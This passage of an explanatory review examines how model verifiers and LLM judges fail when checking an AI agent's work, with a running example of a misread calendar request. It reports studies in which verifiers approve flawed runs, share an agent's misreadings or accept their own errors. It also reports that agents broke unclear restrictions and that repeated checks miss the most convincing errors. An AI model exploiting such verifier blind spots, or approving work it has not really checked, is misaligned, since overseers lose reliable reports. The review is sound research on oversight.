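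The datasets contained only forced human labels, so Guerdan and colleagues had to simulate the human response sets. They tried different probabilities that someone who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one, using the range they had found among the judges. The 31% is therefore a worst case under plausible assumptions, and the typical loss with real raters could be much smaller. Real response sets may not be needed for every item. In the simulations, collecting both kinds of rating for 100 items was nearly as good as having response sets for every item. A clearly defined "maybe" or "tie" option would also avoid part of the problem, if both the raters and the judge can use it.

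### Ambiguity collapse

A forced choice can do harm even if nobody is measuring the judge. In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) use the term "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a model settles on one of several legitimate interpretations of a term, bypassing the ways in which people normally debate and justify such choices. In 2023, an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to screen its library catalogue for books that depict "sex acts", which a new law prohibited. The Bible is a borderline case under that description, and a plain yes or no from the model makes the question look settled.

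Gur-Arieh and colleagues give three reasons why a model settling an ambiguous question is different from a person doing so. First, a model is cheap and always available, so one way of resolving a term can spread across many decisions. Second, users tend to treat its confident output as final, whereas they might argue with a colleague. Third, a model's verdict usually lacks the identifiable decision-makers, recorded reasons and way to appeal that an institution usually has when it interprets a rule.

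A task can remain ambiguous even when the judge has a rubric. Gur-Arieh and colleagues discuss a rubric OpenAI wrote for a judge that checks ChatGPT's answers for political bias. It relies on terms such as "legitimate viewpoints" and "appropriate coverage", which different political traditions understand differently. More precise definitions can separate distinct meanings, but they still leave borderline cases. For example, a policy may define harmful content clearly without setting a threshold for how harmful it must be before a moderator should remove it. The judge then makes that value judgment itself, and the result looks as if it followed from the policy.

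Researchers disagree about what to do when judges reach different verdicts on such terms. According to Gur-Arieh and colleagues, He and colleagues had several models apply the principles that Anthropic uses to train its models, and the models disagreed in 85% of scenarios about what counts as "humanity's benefit". He and colleagues treated the disagreement as inconsistency and suggested refining the rules or constraining how models interpret them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think it reflects real differences between reasonable moral views. They would worry more if the models all agreed, because that would suggest that only one reading existed.

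The better response to ambiguity depends on the term. If a community disagrees about what is harmful, rewriting the rule until all the judges agree may just hide the disagreement. In the Thursday case, the user had a particular meeting in mind, so a clearer request would simply be better. Even so, if the verifier chooses a reading without saying so and reports only "accepted", the user has no reason to check which meeting was removed.

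*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* is a conceptual paper with no experiments of its own, so it doesn't show how often these harms occur. It also acknowledges that models often have to choose one interpretation to be useful. Its argument is therefore strongest against judges that don't indicate that they chose an interpretation. As one alternative, the paper describes a moderation system that judges each case against several paraphrases of the same policy and sends the case to a person if the verdicts differ.

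### Wrong verdicts and defensible ones

When a verifier and a person disagree, the verifier may be wrong or may have used another defensible reading. A verdict is defensible if it is correct under at least one reading that fits everything the verifier was given. Accepting the cancellation of a Wednesday meeting is therefore not defensible, while accepting the cancellation of the 10:00 meeting is defensible if the verifier has only the request and the calendar. It stops being defensible if the conversation also contains a message about the client postponing, because that message suggests the request refers to the 15:00 call.

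A defensible verdict can still be a false accept, as it is here, because the user meant the client call. Response sets are therefore limited as a standard for agents. They record which labels raters consider acceptable given the information they have, but the user may know something that rules out half of those labels. For a contested word such as "harmful", there may be no such fact, and a set of acceptable labels may be the most accurate record available.

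The two kinds of error need different fixes. A stronger model or a more careful check might catch the Wednesday cancellation, since the evidence is in the calendar. But if the user is equally likely to have meant either Thursday meeting, no verifier's judgment can match the user's intention more than half the time on average.

### Human disagreement as a ceiling

If people disagree with one another, a judge can't agree with all of them. Suppose everyone gives the same label to 80 out of 100 items and people split 60 to 40 on the other 20. A judge that always gives the more popular label will match a randomly chosen person on 80 + 12 = 92 items on average, and no judge can do better on average. Comparing the judge with the majority of three raters instead raises this maximum only to about 93, because three people drawn from a group that splits 60 to 40 will favor the less popular label about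 35% of the time.

A judge that scores 92% in this example has therefore made no avoidable mistakes, although its measured error rate is 8%. A score well above the ceiling would be suspicious and might mean, for instance, that the judge's training data included the labels. Chehbouni and colleagues note that models have memorised parts of popular benchmarks, though researchers do not yet know how much this inflates judges' scores.

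Disagreement among human raters can also make a judge look better than it is. Chehbouni and colleagues cite work by Elangovan and colleagues showing that a judge's correlation with human raters can look artificially high when the human labels are very uncertain. Some human disagreement comes from poor instructions. Howcroft and colleagues, whom they also cite, reviewed twenty years of research and found vague instructions to annotators and criteria that were defined inconsistently or not at all. Low agreement among raters may therefore mean that the question is open, or only that the researchers asked it badly.

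*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* suggests that people differ more in how they score individual criteria than in how they combine them. The study involved no model judge. It used MultiPref, a dataset in which people scored pairs of responses on several criteria and also chose between them. The criterion scores favored the rejected response in only 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons when they came from the person who made the choice, but in 28.8% when they were averages from other raters. A judge that perfectly reproduced the average scores would therefore still contradict many individual choices.

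### Agreement on clear criteria

Defenders of model judges can reply that many criteria are much clearer than these. A competent judge and a person should almost always agree on whether an event still exists in a calendar. Chehbouni and colleagues acknowledge that early studies found a fair correlation between model judges' ratings and human ratings, which helped make model judges popular. Choi and colleagues designed their checklists in light of earlier evidence that rubrics for a specific question match human judgments better than general rubrics do.

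Human ratings are also more consistent when a case is clear. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* reports that the verdict from the criterion scores disagreed with the human choice in 0.9% of pairs where one response was at least as good on every criterion, and in 3.9% of pairs that only an added rule about trade-offs could decide.

These figures come from human scores, so they don't measure how much clarity improves a model judge. A better test would compare the same judge with several people on clear and unclear criteria. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning in German law, does part of this. It compares its main judge with several human graders on a subset of the tasks, so the disagreement among the graders can be measured too. It also reruns the judge and tries five other judges. However, the judge receives a reference solution with each task, so a person has already done much of the interpretation.

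High agreement with human raters on a detailed rubric may therefore show only that the verifier can check evidence against criteria that someone else has made clear. For the Thursday request, a rubric might require the agent to remove one Thursday meeting, leave all other events alone and report what it had done. A verifier and a human rater could agree that the agent met all three requirements, and so pass the run that cancelled the wrong meeting.

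## Why the verifier often accepts the agent's errors

When the user meant the 15:00 client call and the agent cancels the 10:00 team meeting, a second model acting as verifier could catch the error, but it often accepts the work. The verifier may find the same wrong reading the most natural one, the agent's actions or report may make that reading look right, or the agent may have done everything else so well that nothing looks out of place. When the agent and the verifier adopt the same wrong reading, they have a shared misreading, and the verifier's approval is no evidence that the agent understood the user.

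### When the same mistake comes naturally to both models

A verifier needs some idea of the right result before it can judge the agent's. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Variation in Verification* that verifiers tend to write their own solution to a problem and compare it with the one they are checking. On hard problems, this led them to reject correct work, and in 39.1% of those false rejects the verifier's own solution contained a mistake. The same habit leads a verifier to accept a wrong solution when its own mistake matches the agent's.

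When two language models both answer a question wrongly, they choose the same wrong answer more often than chance would suggest. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions both got wrong. On a leaderboard of 71 models, where each question had three wrong options, random choice would produce a match a third of the time, but the average pair matched 60% of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the chance level was 12.7% and the average was 42.3%. Pairs from the same company or with the same underlying architecture matched more often. So did pairs of accurate models, even after the researchers allowed for those similarities.

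Kim and colleagues also used single models as judges, counting an answer as correct whenever it matched the judge's own. The judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves because they accepted wrong answers that they shared. They understated the accuracy of stronger models because they rejected right answers whenever their own were wrong.

Two models can choose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict simply because exam writers make some wrong options tempting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and it was often a tempting one. The agent and the verifier may have nothing else in common, but the verifier accepts the error whatever the reason they agree.

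Some of these shared errors may not be errors. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same answer and were marked wrong. In six of them, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct. These questions were exceptions, as most in the test had a single, correctly labelled answer. But where a question has two defensible answers, a count of shared errors may partly measure a shared preference for the one the examiner didn't intend.

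*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models are especially likely to accept their own errors. Six small open models answered questions about medical images, such as how many objects were visible or which side of the body something was on. The researchers then had all six models judge the wrong answers in fresh conversations, without telling them which model had written each one. Every model accepted its own wrong answers more readily than it accepted the others'. After the researchers adjusted for how lenient each verifier was and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds of acceptance were still 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the verifier had made the error itself. For a verifier that accepts 60% of other models' wrong answers, this would mean accepting about 78% to 93% of its own.

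A model might recognise its own style even without a name attached, but another of their tests suggests a simpler explanation. Jin and colleagues had the models answer the question again without seeing the earlier answer. In 79.0% of cases the new answer was the same as the original error or compatible with it. The models were looking at the image again and making the same mistake again. (Any two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are identical, so questions with few possible answers may account for part of this figure.)

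The models were also lenient in general. When they checked only their own answers, they accepted 71.0% of the wrong ones. Medical images may be an unusually hard case, since the rate was 22 to 34 percentage points lower on general images in a smaller comparison.

When a request is ambiguous, two models that are both wrong have even less room to differ. A multiple-choice question may have nine wrong options, but an ambiguous request often has only two plausible readings, one of them wrong. If both models choose the wrong one of two Thursday meetings, they have chosen the same meeting. How often this happens depends on how strongly both models favour the same reading. *ClarEval* (2026), a test of whether coding agents ask for clarification, gives the example of an agent that always takes "clean up" to mean running a command that deletes rows with missing values. It calls such a likely but unchecked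 assumption a "silent failure", and found that this was the most common failure when the agent had only one turn. A verifier with similar training would probably assume the same meaning, although *ClarEval* tested only the agents.

Some ambiguous requests have no reading that models consistently favour. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) tested models on 5,216 ambiguous versions of 1,304 programming tasks. One version used the phrase "filtered by", which can mean keeping the matching items or removing them. Models frequently wrote incompatible programs for the same wording on different attempts. Even the same model, called again as the verifier, might pick the other reading and reject the agent's work. The agent and verifier are therefore most likely to share a misreading when both strongly favour one reading and the user meant the other.

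### How the agent's work steers the verifier

A verifier that has not settled on an interpretation of the user's request may adopt the agent's interpretation, especially if it treats the agent's report as reliable. The agent's actions can have a similar effect even without a report. For example, if the record shows that the agent opened the 10:00 entry, deleted it and sent the team an apology, the user appears to have asked it to cancel the team meeting.

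Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) use the term "agreement bias" for verifiers' tendency to approve flawed behaviour in *Let's Think in Two Steps*. They collected about 1,300 records of agents working in a web browser or on a desktop computer. Various models then saw the screenshots and actions and labelled each run a success, a partial success or a failure. The researchers checked these labels against the scripts that came with the two benchmarks, after correcting some faults in the scripts. The paper's summary gives failure detection "as low as 50%", but its detailed results are lower for several models, some of which are shown in the table.

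| Verifier | Successful runs accepted | Failed runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 86% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 55% |
| Qwen3-235B | 93% | 51% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 96% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Lite | 96% | 34% |

GPT-4.1 Mini therefore accepted 60% of the failed runs. It also recognised 96% of the successes, but that figure alone makes it look much more reliable than it was. The web agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and the desktop agent on a specialised model called UI-TARS, so most of these verifiers were judging a different model's work. Neither using a different model as the verifier nor taking a majority vote over several verdicts from the same verifier removed the bias.

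Some errors involved steps that the request implied but didn't state. For example, an agent asked to buy the cheapest product of a certain kind searched for the product and put the first result in the basket without sorting by price. The verifier passed the run. Andrade and colleagues found that verifiers often wrote reasoning that justified a flawed run, so a detailed explanation is not a sign that the verifier checked the right thing.

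These verifiers saw none of the agent's own text, so the results show that verifiers approve too much even without a report, not that agents' reports mislead them. The evidence that seeing the work first affects the verdict is better. In a second version of the test, the verifier wrote down what a successful run should involve, based on the task and limited information such as the opening screenshot, before judging the run. Every model caught more failures this way, with GPT-4.1 rising from 64% to 78% and GPT-5 from 78% to 87%. The models had the knowledge to spot these failures but didn't use it when they judged the finished run directly.

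Verifiers can also accept a plausible answer after the evidence has changed. In another test, Jin and colleagues replaced each medical image with a similar one from the same dataset and had the verifiers judge the same answers again. The verifiers still accepted 66.4% of the wrong answers they had accepted before, and 70.4% of the correct ones. Similar images sometimes support the same answer, so the verifiers should still accept some answers. But if they had been checking details of the image, the gap between the two figures would probably be larger.

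False approval does more damage when the agent uses the verdict to decide whether to revise its work. Jin and colleagues had a model answer questions, then check and revise its answers over five rounds. Depending on the dataset, 66.9% to 96.0% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end and had the verifier's approval. Only 1.5% to 5.9% were corrected. An ordinary verifier also helped Andrade and colleagues' web agent only slightly, raising its success rate from 45% to 46%. The version that wrote down its expectations first raised it to 54%.

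### Why stronger agents' errors are harder to catch

A better agent makes fewer errors, but a verifier catches a smaller share of them. Zhou and colleagues had 15 models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning, and then had each model judge solutions from all 15. To make the comparison fair, they measured how well verifiers caught errors using only problems that every model had got wrong at least once.

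In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, but 83% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The two Qwen models come from the same developer, so their similarity may explain part of the increase. But nearly all the verifiers accepted a larger share of wrong solutions from stronger models, in all three subjects. Their ability to recognise correct solutions changed much less.

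Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the different kinds of error that weak and strong models make. A weak model contradicts itself or makes an obvious slip, while a strong model may overlook a case at the start and then reason consistently from there. The researchers had another model count surface errors, and it found fewer in the stronger models' solutions. This supports the explanation, though the count also depends on a model's judgment.

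A misread request is an extreme case of an early mistake followed by sound work. The agent that deletes the team meeting, tells the team and leaves every other entry alone has done the wrong task without making any other mistake. A less careful agent might also have deleted a meeting on Friday, and the verifier would have rejected the run because of that. Similarly, the agents in Huang and colleagues' tests finished about as many tasks as usual when a restriction was unclear or missing, but mostly broke the restriction.

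A user who upgrades the agent but keeps the same verifier can expect the verifier to improve accuracy less, though the accepted work may still be better overall because the stronger agent makes fewer errors to begin with. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to filter two Gemma models' solutions to fairly easy mathematics problems. Before filtering, the larger model was 10.3 percentage points more accurate. Among the accepted solutions, its lead was 2.5 points, mainly because GPT-4o had removed more of the smaller model's errors.

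### The Erdős problems

None of these experiments with verifiers varied how ambiguous the task was. Kim and colleagues and Jin and colleagues compared different pairs of models. Andrade and colleagues varied the verifiers and their instructions. Their tasks included vague terms, such as "opaque" for a phone case, but they had no clearer version of each task for comparison. Zhou and colleagues varied the difficulty of the problems, which is different from ambiguity. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* and Huang and colleagues did vary ambiguity, but tested only the models doing the task.

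The closest thing to a test of verification under ambiguity is a project in which the ambiguity was accidental. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) describes how a team from Google DeepMind and several universities ran a research agent called Aletheia on problems left by the twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős. They used the 700 problems that Thomas Bloom's online catalogue listed as open in December 2025. Aletheia is built on Google's Gemini Deep Think and includes a verifier that judges proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose. The team used the verifier to narrow the answers down to a number that people could check.

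| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems given to Aletheia | 700 |
| Answers that came back as potentially correct | 212 |
| Answers that people could mark as right or wrong | 200 |
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct only for an unintended reading | 50 |
| Correct for the problem Erdős intended | 13 |

The 50 answers in the second-last row were valid proofs of statements Erdős hadn't meant. Of the 200 answers, 31.5% were correct for the problems as worded, but 6.5% were correct for the problems as he intended them. The verifier passed 187 wrong answers in total, of which 50 were misreadings and 137 had ordinary mathematical faults. The paper gives no grades for the answers that didn't pass, so its figures aren't enough to calculate a false accept rate.

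In most cases the misreading came from a technical term with more than one accepted meaning. For example, "convolution" is a way of combining two functions. To find the result at 4, additive convolution uses pairs of numbers that add up to 4, such as 1 and 3, while Dirichlet convolution uses pairs that multiply to 4, such as 1 and 4. Bloom's site explains which conventions it follows, which would have settled the question, but the team hadn't given Aletheia that information, and its verifier apparently didn't have it either.

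Open problems are also prone to this kind of error. Mathematicians have failed for years to solve the problem as intended, or at least nobody has found a published solution, but an unintended reading often makes it trivial. If an agent tries several approaches, the easy reading is the most likely to produce a valid proof, and a verifier that looks for valid proofs will accept it. Misreadings can therefore be more common among the accepted answers than among all the agent's attempts, even when the verifier judges the mathematics perfectly. Something similar could happen with any task that has an easy reading and a hard one.

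Correcting the instructions would not have fixed every case. Some problems had been miscopied onto the site, and a few contained Erdős's own mistakes. Aletheia solved problem 75, a non-trivial problem, exactly as the site stated it, and the site had copied it accurately from one of Erdős's papers. Outside experts then told the team that Erdős had formulated it wrongly in that paper. A formal proof checked by computer would also have passed, because such a check takes the statement as given. Feng and colleagues found that the longest and hardest part of the project was determining whether solutions were already in the literature and whether they addressed the intended problem.

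A missing convention can also lead a verifier to reject sound reasoning. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) discusses a problem for which mathematicians conventionally assume that certain groups are "linear", although not all such groups are. A verifier that doesn't know the convention may report the assumption as a flaw and overlook a real error elsewhere. The researchers had to add the assumption to the text before they could test whether the verifier would find the real error. A false accept is likely when the agent and verifier both lack a convention, while a false reject is more likely when only the verifier lacks it.

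The Erdős project shows that shared misreadings happen in serious work, but it doesn't show how much the ambiguity contributed. To measure that, the team would have had to rerun Aletheia on the same problems with Bloom's conventions included.

### Using a different model as the verifier

If a model tends to repeat its own mistakes, having a different model check the work may help, but the two models may still share some mistakes. Software engineers once hoped that programs would rarely share mistakes if separate people wrote them independently from one specification. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested such programs in 1986, the programs failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

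Using a different language model as the verifier does seem to help. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems, including Sudoku, mathematics and general knowledge. They measured "verifier gain", which is the percentage of accepted answers that are right minus the percentage the agent gets right without a verifier. If an agent is right 60% of the time and 75% of the accepted answers are right, the gain is 15 percentage points. Gains were smallest when models checked themselves and largest when they checked models from another family (a group of related models, such as Llama 3). Gains from checking other models in the same family usually fell in between.

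More capable models were worse at catching their own errors and those of models in the same family, but slightly better at catching errors from other families. Lu and colleagues also found that the more a verifier's solutions resembled the agent's, the more of the agent's wrong answers it accepted. This held even between families, so whether two models share a family is only a rough guide to how differently they approach a problem.

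Self-checking may add so little partly because newer models already check their work while solving a problem. Lu and colleagues searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of solutions by Qwen3 models and 73% of those by DeepSeek models, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A model that checks its work this way has probably corrected the errors it can recognise before it submits an answer.

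These gains may not carry over fully to ambiguous requests. They were largest for logic and mathematics, and smaller for questions that depend on factual recall, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it. Interpreting a request is more like recall, because a verifier from another model family has no more information than the agent about what the user meant.

Kim and colleagues found that accurate models make more similar errors even when they come from different companies. This is also compatible with Lu and colleagues' results, because Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong. A strong verifier from another family gets fewer questions wrong, so it can catch more errors overall while sharing a larger proportion of those that remain.

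*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), a single-author preprint, looked at errors in longer pieces of work. Claude Opus 4.6 had written 30 pieces in Korean (programs, technical tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. Two reviews by the same model in fresh sessions found 64 of the 150 errors (42.7%). One review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 85 (56.7%) with the same number of calls. Both reviews found 35 of those 85, and only one review found each of the other 50.

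The improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from its being a different model. On the 29 pieces where Song could make the comparison, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82. The difference of about 4 percentage points was not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from another developer, did no better as a reviewer than Claude did. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would need several models of similar ability, each used as both author and reviewer.

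The exact size of the improvement is also doubtful. The same-model reviews varied widely, finding 56, 37 and 29 errors in three rounds, and the headline comparison used one of the more favourable combinations. The reviews were scored by a program that could count a planted error as found when the reviewer had named the right line but not identified the problem. Song didn't check the scoring by hand.

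The reviewers in the comparison that gave 56.7% and 42.7% also couldn't detect a misread request, because they saw only the finished piece, not the request. They could notice that a tutorial contradicted itself, but not that the user had wanted a tutorial on something else. Lu and colleagues gave their verifiers both the problem and the answer, but didn't vary how clear the problem was.

Using a different model as the verifier would help with an ambiguous request if that model favoured a different reading, but the verifier would then also reject some correct actions. For example, a verifier that takes "my Thursday meeting" to mean the client call will reject the agent's cancellation of the team meeting, whether or not the user wanted that meeting cancelled.

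## How agent and verifier errors combine

When a verifier accepts the agent's cancellation of a Thursday meeting, the user learns something only if the verifier would have been less likely to accept the wrong cancellation. How much the user learns depends on the share of the agent's work that is correct (*p*), the verifier's false reject rate (*r*) and its false accept rate (*a*). Of all the agent's work, a share *p*(1 − *r*) is correct and passes, while a share (1 − *p*)*a* is wrong and passes. Precision, the share of accepted work that is correct, is therefore:

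precision = *p*(1 − *r*) / [*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*a*]

An acceptance multiplies the odds that the work is correct by (1 − *r*)/*a*, where *r* is the share of correct work the verifier rejects and *a* is the share of wrong work it accepts. If the agent is right nine times out of ten, the odds are 9 to 1 before any check. A verifier that accepts 95% of correct work and 10% of wrong work multiplies them by 9.5, to 85.5 to 1. A verifier that accepts wrong work as often as correct work leaves the odds unchanged, however strict it is.

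When a request is ambiguous, a verifier can accept wrong work more readily than correct work, which makes the accepted work less reliable than unchecked work. Suppose the agent picks the user's reading half the time, but the verifier favours the other reading, accepting 90% of the work based on it and 30% of the work based on the user's. Only a quarter of the accepted work is then correct, compared with half of the unchecked work.

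### A mixture of clear and ambiguous tasks

Most agents receive both clear and ambiguous requests. The numbers below are invented, and describe 1,000 tasks of which a fifth are ambiguous.

| | 800 clear tasks | 200 ambiguous tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's accuracy | 90% | 50% | 82% |
| False reject rate | 5% | 20% | 6.8% |
| False accept rate | 10% | 70% | 43.3% |
| Correct and accepted | 684 | 80 | 764 |
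| Wrong and accepted | 8 | 70 | 78 |
| Precision | 98.8% | 53.3% | 90.7% |

Checking reduces the error rate from 18% across all work to 9.3% in accepted work. About 90% of the remaining errors come from the ambiguous fifth of tasks, where approval raises the chance that the work is right only from 50% to 53%. A user who sees only the word "accepted" can't tell whether the work has a 99% chance of being right or a 53% chance.

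If a second check has the same error rates for each kind of task, and only work that passes both checks is kept, errors fall to 6.5% of accepted work. Using only the pooled rates in the last column and treating the two checks as independent would give 4.5%. That estimate is too low because the first check changes the mix of errors. Of the 78 wrong results that reach the second check, 70 come from ambiguous tasks, so the second check accepts 64% of the 78 instead of the pooled rate of 43%.

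Even the 6.5% figure is optimistic, because it assumes that the second verdict on an ambiguous task is independent of the first, with another 30% chance of catching the error. If the verifier instead interprets each ambiguous task the same way every time and repeats its verdict, all 70 errors pass again and 8.8% of the accepted work is wrong.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, found the same problem with pooled rates in real verdicts. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, judges' error rates varied with the difficulty of the question. Iyengar predicted how much accuracy would improve if each of 64 candidate answers were judged nine times instead of once. Using pooled error rates, Iyengar predicted a gain of 10.0 percentage points. Using each question's own rates, the predicted gain was 4.6 points. The measured gain was 4.8.

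Pooled verdicts can also mislead estimates of the agent's accuracy. If the verifier accepts a share *A* of the work, the agent's accuracy is (*A* − *a*)/(1 − *r* − *a*). The denominator is 0.85 for the clear tasks above but only 0.1 for the ambiguous ones, so a small mistake in the verifier's estimated error rates has a large effect on the ambiguous tasks. The verifier accepts 75% of the ambiguous work, and the formula gives the correct accuracy of 50% when the true error rates are used. If the false accept rate is estimated at 65% instead of 70%, the formula gives 67%.

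In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the agent's failure rate and the judge's error rates together, using a small set of human labels and a much larger set of the judge's verdicts. They point out that a single pair of error rates combines cases of different difficulty. When they split the cases by the judge's confidence, the mean squared error was up to about 30% lower than that of the strongest alternative they tested. However, confidence may be a poor way to find ambiguous tasks, because a verifier that considers only one reading of a task can be confident in its verdict even when other readings are possible.

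### Why each further check catches less

In the example, the false accept rate took only two values. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) gives a general theory in which every wrong answer has its own probability of passing a check. An answer is accepted only if it passes *k* checks in a row. If a wrong answer passes each check with probability α, it passes all *k* with probability α*ᵏ*, and the overall false accept rate, *A*, is the average of α*ᵏ* over the wrong answers. If the verifier never rejects correct work, precision is *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*A*).

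Treating the checks as independent means averaging α first and then raising the average to the power *k*, which underestimates the share of wrong answers that pass all *k* checks whenever α varies. Suppose half of the wrong answers pass a check 90% of the time and the other half pass 10% of the time. The average is 50%, so if the checks were independent, 25% would pass two checks and 3% would pass five. The actual figures are 41% and about 30%.

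The first check in this example removes most of the obvious errors but few of the convincing ones, so nine in ten errors that reach the second check are convincing. Han calls this a survivorship effect. Each later check receives only the errors that passed the earlier ones, which are the errors most likely to pass again.

Han's main example starts with an agent that is right half the time and a verifier that accepts 30% of wrong answers on average. Two verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3.

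| Number of checks | Precision if checks were independent | Precision with correlated checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.769 | 0.769 |
| 5 | 0.998 | 0.953 |
| 10 | 0.999994 | 0.982 |

The two columns agree after one check, so a developer who tests only one would see nothing wrong with assuming independence. The true error rate is about 20 times the predicted rate after five checks and about 3,000 times after ten. By Han's formula, a wrong answer that has passed four checks has a 74% chance of passing the fifth.

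Precision in this example still approaches 100%, though slowly. It wouldn't if some errors passed every check. If a share *c* of wrong answers always passes, precision can't rise above *p*/[*p* + (1 − *p*)*c*], however many checks the developer adds. For an agent that is right half the time, this limit is 91% if the verifier always misses a tenth of the errors and 67% if it always misses half of them. If the agent and verifier always share the same reading of "my Thursday meeting", *c* is 1 and precision stays at the agent's 50%.

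Further checks can lower precision when the verifier also rejects correct work. In another of Han's examples, the verifier accepts 67% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones on average, but few correct answers are clear enough to pass nearly every time. Precision rises from 69% after one check to 79% after five, then falls to 62% after twenty, because by then most of the correct answers have been rejected while the most convincing errors keep passing. If the checks had been independent of each other, with the same average rates, precision would have come close to 100%.

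Han tested the theory only on synthetic data generated by the kind of process it assumes, so the tests show that the estimation method recovers known values, not that real verifiers behave this way. The theory also uses a single number to represent everything that makes an answer convincing, which suits repeated calls to one verifier better than calls to several different ones. Iyengar's data do show the variation that the theory needs. Of 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, a third passed at least six of eight model judges, even though the judges accepted only about half of the wrong answers on average.

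A developer can estimate the correlation from as few as two verdicts on each of many known errors, provided the agent itself made those errors. Finding the ceiling takes many more verdicts per error. Han simulated one verifier that always accepted a tenth of the errors and another that accepted the same tenth 97% of the time. Only the first has a ceiling, at 91%, but the two looked nearly the same with five verdicts per error and became distinguishable with fifty.

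### Trying again until something passes

This section has so far assumed that rejected work is discarded, but developers often have the agent try again until the verifier accepts an attempt. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) showed that false accepts limit the accuracy of this method, however much computing power the developer uses.

Suppose an agent solves a hard task 10% of the time, and the verifier rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 20% of wrong ones. Each attempt then has a 9% chance of producing an accepted correct answer and an 18% chance of producing an accepted wrong one. Two thirds of accepted answers are therefore wrong, no matter how many attempts it takes to get one accepted.

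Iyengar gives an exact formula for the chance of ending with a correct answer after at most *N* attempts. It is the verifier's precision multiplied by 1 − (1 − *s*)*ᴺ*, where *s* is the chance that the verifier accepts any one attempt. In the example, *s* is 27%, and the chance of ending with a correct answer rises from 9% with one attempt to 32% with ten, but it can never exceed the precision, 33%. The chance of ending with a wrong answer rises from 18% to 64%. At least one of ten independent attempts would be correct in 65% of cases, but in about half of those the verifier would accept a wrong answer instead.

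Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. At a precision of one third, each correct answer comes with two wrong ones. If a wrong answer does more than half as much harm as a correct answer does good, the best number of attempts is zero. Stroebl and colleagues tested this trade-off on short programming problems. Their verifier was the problems' original unit tests, which are small programs that run the code and compare its output with the expected result. They used a more extensive set of tests to find the errors the verifier missed. When they penalized wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and sometimes zero.

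More attempts also change which tasks get an answer. In the mixed example, the verifier rejected the first attempt on 158 of the 1,000 tasks. If the agent kept trying until every task had an accepted result, about 16% of the results on those 158 tasks would be wrong, compared with 9.3% of the results accepted at the first attempt. The error rate is higher because tasks that need another attempt are more often ambiguous, and precision on ambiguous tasks is only 53%.

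A higher false reject rate lowers precision because correct answers make up a smaller share of whatever passes. In the hard task above, raising that rate from 10% to 50% would lower precision from 33% to about 22%. The precision formula therefore doesn't support Han's claim that when an agent can try again, wrongly rejected answers take extra time but don't lower precision.

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) proves that if a verifier never rejects correct work and its false accept rate stays the same, the share of accepted answers that are wrong always rises as the agent's accuracy falls. With the error rates from the hard task, raising the agent's accuracy to 90% would raise the share of accepted answers that are correct from 33% to 98%.

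But stronger agents' errors are harder to catch, so the false accept rate rises as agents improve. On programming problems, Iyengar found that the original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues found that among the programs that passed, those by weaker models were more often wrong. Both can be true because weaker models write more wrong programs. If the strong model were right 90% of the time and the weak one 10%, these false accept rates would leave about 3% of the strong model's accepted programs wrong and 12% of the weak model's. A weak model may therefore never match a single attempt by a strong one, even with unlimited retries.

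### When the agent acts on a wrong rejection

A verifier's objection can also lead the agent to revise its work. The revision may fix a real error, or it may damage correct work if the objection was wrong. Final accuracy is the original accuracy plus the share of work the agent fixes, minus the share it damages.

*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) counted both agent and verifier errors on 100 olympiad mathematics problems. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved 52 of them. Different reviewers then judged the same solutions, and the solver had one chance to revise each solution that a reviewer rejected.

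When the solver reviewed its own work, it caught 85% of its errors but also rejected 18 of its 52 correct answers. It changed only three of those 18, and all three became wrong. It also corrected nine wrong answers and finished with 58 correct, an improvement that was not statistically significant. The damage was small mostly because the solver left the other 15 rejected answers unchanged. If all 18 had become wrong, it would have finished with 43 correct.

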